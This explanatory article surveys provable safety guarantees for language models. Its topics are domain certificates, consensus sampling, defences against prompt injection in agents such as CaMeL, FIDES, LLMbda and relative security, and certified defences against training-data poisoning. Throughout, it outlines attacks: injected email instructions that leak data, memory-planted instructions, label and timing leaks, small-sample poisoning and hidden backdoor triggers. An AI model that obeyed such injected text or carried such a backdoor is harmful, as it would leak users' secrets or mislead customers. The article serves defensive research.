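Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains:

| Permitted domain | General model | Guide's parameters | Forbidden test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million | Film reviews and an old Bible, among others |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | Other newsgroups and the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

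They first set k so that the software rejected 10% of permitted texts. In every domain, 95% of the forbidden test texts then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. A bound this low is less impressive than it sounds, because any particular long text is improbable. In the worked example, L itself writes the poem with a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

A fairer comparison is with the probability that L gives the same text after an ordinary prompt. For the medical chatbot, the median bound was about 10²⁴ times lower than this ordinary probability. The results were more mixed for off-topic answers that Llama had generated itself. The median bound was 10³³ times lower, but for a tenth of the answers the bound was at least 10⁸ times higher.

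A domain certificate is harder to get because it depends on the worst text in the sample. For medical questions, achieving an ε of 10⁻⁵ required rejecting 15% of permitted answers. At ten requests a second, this ε would allow the worst text to appear about 3,000 times a year. Sampling up to five answers from L roughly halved the rejections for k above 2 and raised the bound only fivefold.

The researchers also measured how often the model answered benchmark questions correctly and the software accepted the answer. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. On medical questions from MMLU, the score was only 37.1% even at ε = 1, which imposes no limit, and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The guide was trained on PubMedQA, and Emde and colleagues attribute the lower MMLU scores to the difference between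 the two sets of questions.

A shop would probably get worse answers if it used the guide alone as its chatbot. On an artificial sorting task, a small model trained only on permitted examples produced valid results 60% to 67% of the time, compared with more than 91% for the general model. The guide only has to recognise permitted text, which is easier than writing good answers.

But the guide checks only whether a response is on topic, not whether it is true. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about filing tax returns but a terrible one about showering, and the guide isn't given the question. Emde and colleagues expect VALID to keep a model on topic but not to align it with its developer's values. A promise of a €5,000 refund is on topic for a furniture shop, so VALID would probably let it through.

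### The idea came from copyright

VALID adapts a method by Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, who wanted to limit how often a model reproduces works from its training data. They compare the model p with a "safe" model that had no access to the copyrighted work C. In the strictest version of their definition, p is k-near access-free if for every prompt x, every work C and every output y,

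p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

Here k is the allowance for the whole output, while VALID allows k bits per token. Adding up the inequality over all outputs that resemble C gives

Pr[p's output resembles C | x] ≤ 2^k × Pr[the safe model's output resembles C | x]

This bound covers a whole set of texts. It is useful because a model that has never seen a novel will hardly ever write a page of it by accident.

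The safe model reads the prompt, unlike VALID's guide. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, the safe model will probably copy it, so the definition permits p to copy it too. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor. But the definition would not be enough for a shop that wants no poems at all.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. At least one of the two models is then trained without C. The combined model gives every output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If these smaller probabilities sum to a quarter for some prompt, rescaling them to sum to one multiplies each by four, so k is 2 bits for that prompt.

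Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that the definition can permit verbatim copying. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so a model with an arbitrarily small k can leak a little of its training data in every answer until a user has reconstructed all of it. In the construction with two halves, k depends on the prompt and can become too large to give a meaningful limit. With a contrived training method, a user who describes only the ideas of a book, which copyright doesn't protect, gets the book itself. Cohen designed these models to break the definition and grants that the definition may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

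The definition also faces legal objections. Cohen cites scholars who point out that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) argues that definitions like this one forbid too much, because the law sometimes encourages the use of protected expression, and too little, because a model that never saw a work may still pick up its wording from another work that borrowed from it.

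Cohen proposes protecting users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it. Differentially private training does this for a user's whole interaction with the model, if at most one training item derives from each copyrighted work. But the bound is loose. With a privacy parameter of 5 and 200,000 copyrighted works, it is about 30 million times the user's risk of copying with a model that had never seen the work.

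### Asking several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the copyright method to unsafe outputs of any kind. Suppose the shop has m models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The software picks a model at random and draws an answer y. It accepts y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities of y) / (average of all m probabilities of y)

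After R rejections, it declines to answer. For every prompt x and every set U of unsafe answers, Kalai and colleagues prove that

Pr[the answer is in U | x] ≤ R × (average probability of U under the s safest models)

In each round, the chance of returning y is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give y. This average is at most y's average probability under any s models, including the safest ones. Summing over the answers in U and the R rounds gives the bound.

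Suppose two of three models each give an unsafe answer to a certain prompt with probability one in a million, and an attacker controls the third, which always gives an unsafe answer. With s = 2 and R = 10, the combined system gives an unsafe answer with probability at most one in 100,000. Unlike an atomic certificate, this bound covers all unsafe answers together, and nobody has to define U.

The system may, however, refuse to answer. If each round has a 30% chance of acceptance, the system refuses about 3% of requests after ten rounds. At 1% per round, it refuses about 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, because even harmless language models may rarely assign similar probabilities to the same exact answer.

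The guarantee holds for every prompt, but it only compares the system with its own models. If a jailbreak works on all three, the bound exceeds 100%. The researchers therefore expect the method to help less against jailbreaks than against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in one model. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying and excluding unsafe models.

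### Averages over prompts

For a single prompt, researchers can now put limits on the total probability of bad answers from existing models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the possible answers token by token, starting with the most probable, and keeps separate totals for the probability of answers that pass a test, answers that fail it and answers not yet resolved. The true failure probability is at least the total for failed answers and at most that total plus the unresolved one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) steers the search towards harmful answers and computes only a lower limit, which can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

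Wadhwa and colleagues also applied their method to collections of prompts that combine requests with adversarial system prompts. They drew 300 prompts per task and called a prompt risky if the model failed the test more than 10% of the time. In the toxic language task, they found with 95% confidence that, for three of the five models, at least 83% of the prompts were risky. For Qwen3 4B, which did best, the lower bound was 14%. They limited answers to 32 tokens and used a classifier to identify the toxic ones.

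A certificate of this kind limits an average over a distribution D of prompts, whereas VALID's bound applies to the worst prompt:

average = Σ D(x) × Pr[B | x]  worst case = maximum over x of Pr[B | x]

The average, like the success rate on a set of known attacks, gives only a lower bound on the worst case. A certificate over a prompt distribution D can therefore show that a model is vulnerable to attackers, but it can show that the model is safe only for users whose prompts follow D.

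Average failure rates over D limit an attacker's success only if the attacker's distribution of prompts must be close to D. If no prompt is more than c times as likely under the attacker's choice as under D, the attacker's success rate is at most c times the average. The collection for toxic language has 50 requests with at least 100 system prompts each, or at least 5,000 combinations. For an attacker who always uses the same combination, c is at least 5,000. An average failure rate of one in 5,000 would therefore be compatible with an attack that always works.

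*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies how rarely a judging model misses attacks. It states that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate its certificates and that they don't cover attackers who adapt.

Some certificates cover whole conversations. *Lumos* (2025) includes a test with three-turn conversations in which the next question depends on whether the model complied with the last one. The attacker can adapt, but only by choosing from a hand-made set of seven questions. A simple way to bound a longer conversation is to multiply the guaranteed chance of a safe answer over all turns, so 99% per turn becomes 82% after 20 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) aims to improve on this by grouping the states of a conversation into modes and looking for the worst feasible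 path between them. The resulting bound can be higher, but it also depends on which paths the researchers count as feasible.

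## Can an agent be proved safe against instructions hidden in what it reads?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will ignore an instruction planted in an email. Developers can instead assume that the model obeys the attacker and prove that the program around it limits the damage. The furniture shop's refund guarantee works this way, since it depends on the payment code, not the model.

This approach suits agents, which use a language model to act through tools such as an inbox or a calendar. Every action an agent takes passes through ordinary code, and people know how to prove properties of code.

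### An email assistant with two models

Suppose the shop's manager tells an email assistant, "Summarise today's customer emails and send the summary to Bob." The assistant acts through tool calls, which are requests to run functions such as "read the inbox" or "send an email". In the simplest design, a single model reads the emails and then chooses the next tool call. If an email contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the model may follow it.

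Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an alternative that splits the work between two models. A trusted planner receives only the manager's request and chooses the tool calls before the assistant opens any email. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails, which are untrusted because anyone could have written them. Its summary goes into a variable, and the planner can have the assistant send that variable's contents to Bob without seeing the text itself. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't cause an extra tool call, though it can still falsify the summary.

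The split isn't enough if the assistant does more with an email than summarise it. Suppose the manager says, "Find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder." The quarantined model has to pick out the address, so an attacker who wrote the email can choose who receives the reminder.

Newer systems therefore add labels and a runtime monitor. The labels record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. The monitor, which is ordinary code, checks the labels on each tool call against a policy and allows or denies the call.

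### CaMeL and its fixed plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, combines all these parts. The planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. In the reminder example, the interpreter records that the address came from an email. If the policy allows emails only to trusted addresses, the assistant can ask the manager to approve any other address. Willison warns that people who are asked to approve too many actions may end up approving everything.

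*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main property control-flow integrity, meaning that the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the program takes but can't add a branch.

How useful this property is depends on which branches the plan contains. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran a test task with CaMeL's policy checks switched off, in which the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the action, and two attacks succeeded.

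CaMeL has no security theorem of its own, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in its label tracking. One is a variant of a problem that computer scientists have known about since the 1970s. Suppose the shop's bank balance is secret and a program has these steps:

1. Set A and B to "true". Both are public.
2. If the balance is above €10,000, set A to "false".
3. If A is "true", set B to "false".
4. If B is "true", send an email.

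The email goes out only if the balance is above €10,000. In that case the program skips the change in step 3, so B keeps its public label and the monitor allows the email. The fact that B did not change reveals that the balance is above €10,000, but the interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. A trusted planner is unlikely to write such a program by accident, but a proof would have to rule it out.

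CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents. One coordinated the others, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The attacker controlled an entry in the database. The coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, and the agent sent the applicants' details to an outside address. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent. None succeeded when the agents also passed untrusted data between them through a separate channel.

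### How many tasks CaMeL completes

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, some with instructions planted in the data. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of the 48 runs (67%) with its policy checks off and 18 (38%) with them on. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the full benchmark but completed 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) when run without attacks, compared with 59 (61%) for SecureClaw.

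Part of the loss comes from models that can't write the programs CaMeL needs. *MetaPermit* (2026) counts 5,581 attacked runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 in which CaMeL was secure but unusable. In 4,706 of them, the assistant made at most two tool calls and then ended with an ordinary message. An assistant that does so little is secure for much the same reason as a chatbot that refuses everything. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their multi-agent version tended to shrink as models became more capable.

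### The labels and policy check in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Its planner chooses tool calls one at a time and doesn't need a complete plan at the start. Every piece of data carries two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it.

When the assistant combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ana, Bob and Carla may read a price list, and Bob, Carla and Dan may read a contract, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. Before a tool call, the monitor can apply two rules:

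- A call with serious consequences must depend only on trusted data.
- Everyone who receives data through the call must be allowed to read it.

If the planner read an untrusted email, all its later decisions would become untrusted too. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables and lets the planner query a quarantined model about them. The planner can restrict the answer to yes or no, for instance to check whether an email requests a meeting. A policy may then allow further calls based on that answer, because the attacker controls only one bit.

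Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of steps that the assistant carries out, and let g be its combined effect on the stored data. If two sets of data d₁ and d₂ differ only in their secrets, then

g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same to the attacker

This prevents the assistant from copying a secret into a public message. However, the definition compares the effects of one fixed sequence of steps, so it doesn't cover what the attacker learns from the assistant's choice of steps. If the assistant sends Dan a greeting only when a secret contract has been signed, receiving the greeting tells Dan about the signing, even though the text contains no secret. The theorem also assumes that the model is deterministic and the labels are correct, and it doesn't account for timing.

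The researchers measured how many AgentDojo tasks each design completed with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, when there was no attack:

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One model, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

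Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the single model and 21 against FIDES, but with checks none succeeded against either. These counts exclude attacks that the benchmark scored incorrectly and a few that the policies allowed, such as Slack messages with no links or confidential information.

### Noninterference in the LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and every step of a computation passes labels on to its results. Code in a model's answer runs with the label of the conversation that produced it. The theorem therefore covers agents that write and run their own programs, and it holds whatever the model writes.

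The property is a form of noninterference, which means that what an observer sees does not depend on inputs that are not allowed to influence it. Since language models are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ₀(r) and μ₁(r) be the probabilities of a public result r under two different secrets. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a run may never finish or the monitor may stop it. The theorem guarantees that there are numbers ω(r), adding up to at most 1, with

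μ₀(r) ≤ ω(r) and μ₁(r) ≤ ω(r) for every r

Suppose an assistant writes "yes" 60% of the time if the manager is free, writes "no" 60% of the time if the manager is busy, and otherwise stops. Then ω would need at least 60% for each answer, a total of 120%, which is more than the possible 100%. So no LLMbda program can behave this way when the calendar is secret. If every run finishes, the probabilities must be identical whether the manager is free or busy.

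Some leakage through stopped runs remains possible. The assistant could write "yes" half the time and stop half the time when the manager is free, and write "yes" or "no" with equal probability when the manager is busy. A "no" then reveals that the manager is busy. Garby and colleagues bound such leaks with

½ × Σ |μ₀(r) − μ₁(r)| ≤ (d₀ + d₁)/2

where d₀ and d₁ are the probabilities that a run doesn't finish. Here both sides equal 25%.

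The interpreter that runs LLMbda programs and calls the language model is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Another theorem shows that the interpreter produces results with exactly the probabilities that the noninterference theorem describes, provided the language model's answers follow the assumed distribution. This brings the proof much closer to the software that customers use, although it doesn't cover the code that contacts the language model over the network. The mathematical model also assumes that all data sources are part of the program.

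Strict tracking would make some ordinary tasks impossible. If the manager asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, untrusted data has to reach the payment tool. LLMbda lets a program "endorse" such data by explicitly relabelling it as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets, but it removes protection against false data.

Their test agent completed 36 of 48 runs of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its checks on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the attacker replaced the bill with a false payment request, and the agent endorsed the file. A label can't distinguish a false bill from a real one if both come from the same untrusted source.

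### A calendar for anyone who asks

Suppose the manager tells the email assistant to send the manager's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker asks for a meeting and receives the calendar. The assistant did what the manager wanted, but it violated noninterference because what the attacker sees depends on the manager's private data.

A developer could write an exception that lets the assistant release the calendar. Computer scientists call this declassification. But every task needs its own exceptions, and they describe what the assistant may reveal rather than what a prompt injection adds.

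Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November, proposes comparing the assistant with a reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. A leak is a pair of possible secrets that the attacker can tell apart, because the same emails from the attacker lead to different observations. The assistant is relatively secure if

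every pair of secrets that the assistant leaks is also a pair that the reference agent leaks

The attacker may send different emails to the reference agent than to the assistant. Suppose the attacker writes "send your calendar" instead of asking for a meeting, and the model obeys. The attacker could have obtained the same calendar from the reference agent with a genuine request, so the assistant is still relatively secure against this injection.

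Now suppose the assistant also has access to a private reset code, and the attacker's email tells it to include the code. If it complies, it is not relatively secure, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code. The manager doesn't have to list the permitted disclosures, because the plan determines them. If the reference agent can reveal at most the calendar, a relatively secure assistant can reveal no more than that.

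The definition limits which secrets the attacker can tell apart, but not how much a single email can reveal. Suppose the assistant's job is to tell customers whether they have guessed a six-digit voucher code. An attacker could already tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them. An injection that reveals the whole code therefore gives the attacker no new pair of codes to tell apart, and the assistant counts as relatively secure. Dongol also defines a stricter, uniform version that excludes this case by requiring that the reference agent's emails not depend on the secrets.

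### What the attacker sees, controls and injects

Dongol's threat model has three axes:

- **Observation** is what the attacker sees, such as messages, their timing or the monitor's refusals.
- **Control of the model** covers which content the model treats as an instruction and when it obeys. The attacker chooses both.
- **Injection** is what an obeyed instruction does. It can make one tool call, run a whole program or falsify the quarantined model's answer.

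Each result holds only for a stated position on all three axes. For example, Dongol analyses an assistant that uses labels similar to CaMeL's and composes a reply from an email and the manager's private notes. The monitor blocks the reply because it may contain private data. This makes the assistant secure against any behaviour of the quarantined model, but it also never sends a legitimate reply. If an error message shows the attacker the blocked reply, the notes can still leak.

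Defences that only mark untrusted text fail in this threat model, however they mark it. The attacker decides how the language model responds, so they can choose one that follows instructions in marked text just as it would in the original.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule that takes tools away from the assistant when it first reads untrusted content. Suppose the manager asks for a summary of an email that tells the assistant to fetch a web address containing the manager's account number. Fetching that address would send the number to the attacker. A fence removes the fetch tool as soon as the assistant reads the email, so the monitor denies the call.

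Dongol's fence theorem states that every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees messages but not their timing, under these conditions:

- The fence revokes every tool that an injection could call, and nothing restores those tools.
- Each injection makes a single tool call.
- The times at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance.

The proof matches the assistant with the reference agent step by step. Whenever the model follows an injected instruction, the monitor silently denies the call while the reference agent waits. All other steps are the same, so the attacker receives the same messages from both. The same argument also proves the uniform version.

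To be safe, the assistant has to give up its tools before it reads the email. If it reads the email, then a secret, and only then gives up its tools, the model can follow instructions hidden in the email and send the secret while it still has the tools. Giving up the tools after the email but before the secret still isn't safe, because the assistant may have private data in its memory from an earlier session.

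An attack can also get past a fence through long-term memory. Dongol models a 2024 attack on ChatGPT in which a web page or document planted an instruction in the chatbot's memory, causing it to leak the user's messages in later conversations. A fence stops this attack if it treats memory as untrusted content, but not if it treats memory as trusted.

An assistant can't answer an email after reading it if the fence has removed the sending tool. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same fence. Relative security also holds automatically for a monitor that denies every call, so someone has to check separately that the assistant still completes its tasks.

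### Messages and their timing

User approval is an alternative to a fence. Suppose the manager's approval allows the assistant to send any one email. An injection can make the assistant use up that approval by sending private data before the planned reply goes out. Approving the exact text is safer, because the monitor then allows only that text.

Even then, the timing of a reply can reveal whether a private note matches it. Suppose the manager has approved the reply "Tuesday", and an injection tries to send the note's contents just before the planned reply. If the note says anything other than "Tuesday", the monitor denies the injected call and the planned reply goes out. If the note says "Tuesday", the injected call succeeds, and the monitor denies the planned reply because the approval has already been used.

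An event-level attacker, who sees only messages, receives a single "Tuesday" in both cases. Dongol proves that exact approval is secure against this attacker if injections can only send messages and the model can't obey them forever. A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens. The message arrives one step earlier if the note matches the reply, so this attacker learns whether they match.

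The event-level definition can also miss leaks, because it compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between consecutive reads. It can miss an injection that makes a visible call for one secret and none for another, even though a real recipient would notice the missing message. The step-level definition catches this case but can miss other leaks, because it compares only runs with the same number of steps.

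### What the proofs leave out

Dongol applied the definitions to 25 small agents and proved for each whether it was secure or leaked in the stated setting. Dongol wrote the proofs with Claude's help, in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker. The agents are test cases for individual mechanisms rather than complete applications.

Relative security concerns leaks, so it doesn't cover an injection that makes the assistant delete every email without revealing anything. The policies of CaMeL and FIDES can block such actions. Relative security also requires a plan that exists before the assistant reads untrusted content. Many agents choose each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

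Dongol also assumes the plan is right. If the planner misunderstands the manager and sends the payroll to all customers, the reference agent does the same, so the assistant still passes. The theorem doesn't cover side channels, such as the size of network packets, or tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

The assumption about when the language model obeys an injected instruction is probably the hardest to defend. A real model often has the user's private data in its context, and an attacker could instruct it to act only if the user's balance exceeds some amount. Dongol's formal model allows the content of an injected call to depend on secrets, but not the decision to make the call. Extending the theorem to decisions that depend on secrets is future work.

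An agent with a correct plan can still be deceived when it has to look at its surroundings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An attacker who controlled an advertisement on a web page could mislead the model that reads the screen, even with the strongest additional checks in the study.

None of these systems stops a user from jailbreaking the model, because all of them trust the user's request. If a customer asks the shop's chatbot for instructions for a weapon, the planner can make a plan to write them without using any untrusted content. The monitor would block this plan only if its policy also covered what the chatbot may tell its own user.

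## What can be proved when the attacker alters the training data?

The defences for agents rely on the planner being trustworthy, but the planner is a language model, and an attacker may have tampered with its training data. Suppose the furniture shop trains its chatbot on old customer conversations, and an attacker took part in some of them. This attacker may never write to the finished chatbot, so a limit on the edits to a prompt doesn't restrict them. A guarantee has to state a limit on what they can do to the training data.

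The bad event is also different, because an attacker can use training examples to plant a backdoor that makes the chatbot give false refund promises only to customers who use a certain phrase. Tests without that phrase would not reveal the backdoor. The guarantee therefore has to hold for each individual prompt the chatbot receives, including prompts that contain the phrase.

### Why the guarantee counts examples

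A limit on what an attacker controls may be better stated as a number of training examples than as a share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share. In models they trained with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make each model write gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, this was 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, whether that dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

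Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. None of the lists contained a German word, so nobody could have found the problem by reading them. A guarantee that depends only on the number of bad examples, whatever they look like, avoids this difficulty.

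### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give such a guarantee for classifiers. Their method has three steps:

1. The software splits the training data into separate parts. A hash function, a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself, decides which part each example joins.
2. It trains one model on each part.
3. Every model labels the input, and the most common label wins.

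A bad example joins one part, so it can change at most one vote. The hash function is essential for this, because if the shop assigned examples to parts in order of arrival, one extra example at the start would move all the later ones to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random seeds, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

Suppose the shop's review classifier has 100 parts. For one review, 70 models vote "spam", 20 vote "genuine" and 10 vote "unclear". In the worst case, every bad example turns a "spam" vote into a "genuine" one, which shrinks the lead of 50 by two. After 24 bad examples the vote is 46 to 44, and "spam" still wins. After 25 it is 45 to 45. In general, r bad examples can't change the result if

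V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2r + 1

where V₁ and V₂ are the two highest vote counts. An altered example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because its new version may join a different part. The certificate therefore covers 24 inserted examples or 12 altered ones. It needs no hardness assumption, and ε is zero even if the attacker knows the hash function and has unlimited computing power.

The shop can calculate the certificate from data that somebody has already poisoned, just as it can from a review that somebody has already edited. If the attacker inserted at most 24 of the training examples, a model trained on the clean data would have given the same label.

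The same reasoning covers a review that contains a trigger, but the shop has to count the votes on that review, because a wide margin on ordinary reviews doesn't carry over to it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses randomised smoothing to cover changes to the training data and the input together, though only for classifiers.

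Using more parts lets the vote withstand more bad examples but leaves each model with less to learn from. Withstanding r bad examples takes at least 2r + 1 parts, even if the vote is unanimous. If a model needs n examples to learn the task and the shop has N, the shop can fill at most N/n parts, so r must be less than N/(2n). *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can do fundamentally better, meaning that the tolerable number of bad examples grows at most in proportion to N/n. The early results fit this, as Levine and Feizi certified at least half of their test images against more than 500 insertions for handwritten digits, which are easy to learn, but against only nine for small photographs.

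### From labels to sentences

Suppose the shop's chatbot writes, "You can return the sofa within 30 days." The models chose "30" by a vote that depended on the words before it. If bad training data changes "You" to "Returns", the models continue from a different text, and the certificate for "30" no longer applies. A changed answer may also be harmless, since there are many good ways to explain a returns policy.

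Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore define two properties for a given number of changes to the training data:

- **Stability** means that the changes can't alter the output at all.
- **Validity** means that they can't produce a particular harmful output.

Suppose 51 of 100 models begin the answer with "You", 49 with "Returns" and none with "Free", the first word of a false promise. One bad example can produce a tie between "You" and "Returns", so the output isn't stable against even one. But for "Free" to win, the attacker has to take votes from both leaders, which requires 34 changes. After 33 changes, "Free" has at most 33 votes, and one of the other words still has at least 34.

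Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this number by always taking votes from whichever outputs are ahead. Their printed formula is correct in this example but wrong when the harmful output already has votes, because it returns the final number of votes that output needs without subtracting those it started with. In the spam example, the formula would certify that at least 45 bad examples are needed to make "genuine" win, although 26 are enough. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the reported validity results are too good.

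### Certificates for longer answers

The simplest way to certify a whole answer is to vote on every token. All models then continue from the winning token, and the certificate for the answer is the weakest one along the way:

r(answer) = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_L)

This solves the problem of the changed beginning. If bad data altered the answer, some token would be the first to change. Everything before it would be unchanged, so its certificate would apply and rule out the change.

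The minimum over tokens understates the protection against a harmful phrase. The attacker has to win the vote on every token, so the strongest per-token certificate would also be valid for the whole phrase. However, the guarantee covers only one exact wording, like the bounds on individual love poems.

Voting on every token is slow because all the models have to wait for one another. In the phrase-level version, each model writes several tokens alone, and the software counts votes for whole phrases. With phrases of five tokens, checking for a harmful text takes a fifth as many rounds. But models may word the same answer differently and split the vote. Ghitu and Wicker found that later phrases often had stronger certificates, because the models tended to fall back on standard refusals, so part of that strength comes from less helpful answers.

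A third certificate covers several prompts together, for an attacker who has to succeed on all of them. Suppose five models answer three questions, and each correct answer wins by three votes to two:

| Question | Models that vote for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 |
| Second | 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | 2, 3, 4 |

One bad example can overturn any one of the three answers, but it can overturn at most two of them at once, because no model is on the winning side for all three.

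For larger cases, Ghitu and Wicker use mixed-integer linear programming, a method for finding the best choice when some quantities must be whole numbers. The program distributes a fixed number of bad examples among the parts to overturn as many answers as possible. If the largest share it can overturn is A, at least 1 − A of the answers survive. The printed theorem mistakenly gives the surviving share as A. Even the corrected statement doesn't identify which answers survive, so it would be little use to a shop that must avoid even one false promise.

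### Tool calls and preference training

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker tested an agent that chooses among 150 tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on each. For the median test request, an attacker would need at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the dataset, to make the agent call a different tool. This number is about the highest possible with 500 votes. The error in the formula probably matters little here, because such a high number against a tool with no votes requires nearly all the models to agree.

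The agent chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model.

The second experiment covers preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. The researchers used 20 parts, which limits any stability certificate to nine changes. They treated the helpful but unsafe response in each test pair as the harmful text. These are the results for OLMo 1B:

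| Changes to the data | First token stable | Average stable length | Harmful first token ruled out | Average length with harmful text ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 6.1 tokens | 100% | 20.8 tokens |
| 5 | 70.2% | 1.4 tokens | 99.1% | 19.3 tokens |
| 9 | 45.5% | 0.5 tokens | 54.8% | 9.2 tokens |

The 100% figure looks suspicious. Unsafe responses often begin with ordinary words such as "I", which the models would probably sometimes choose even without poisoning, and the printed formula would count those cases as safe.

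The certificate for several prompts raises the last figure for nine changes from 9.2 to 22.9 tokens. Ghitu and Wicker calculated it for batches of 100 prompts, so it applies to an attacker who has to succeed across a whole batch.

They also tested a real attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates cover. In the worst case for a single model, the attacker's chosen topic appeared in 48.9% of answers, compared with 5.7% for the vote of 20 models. Ghitu and Wicker list instruction following among the settings they certify but report no separate experiment for it.

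The paper concludes that ordinary fine-tuning is much more secure than preference training, but the comparison is weak because the two experiments used different tasks and different numbers of parts (500 and 20).

### What many models cost

Training many models doesn't have to take longer than training one, because each is trained on only a small part of the data. Wang and Feizi trained 16 smaller image classifiers in a total of 2.9 hours, while one large classifier took 5.3 hours. Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed their 500 tool-calling models in under two hours on a single GPU.

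Using the models is the most computationally demanding part. One tool call took 150 seconds on that GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running all the models at once on more hardware would remove the delay but would not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

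In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train one model per data supplier, generate answers on which the models agree, and train a single new model on those answers. The final chatbot therefore takes little compute to run, but it has no certificate.

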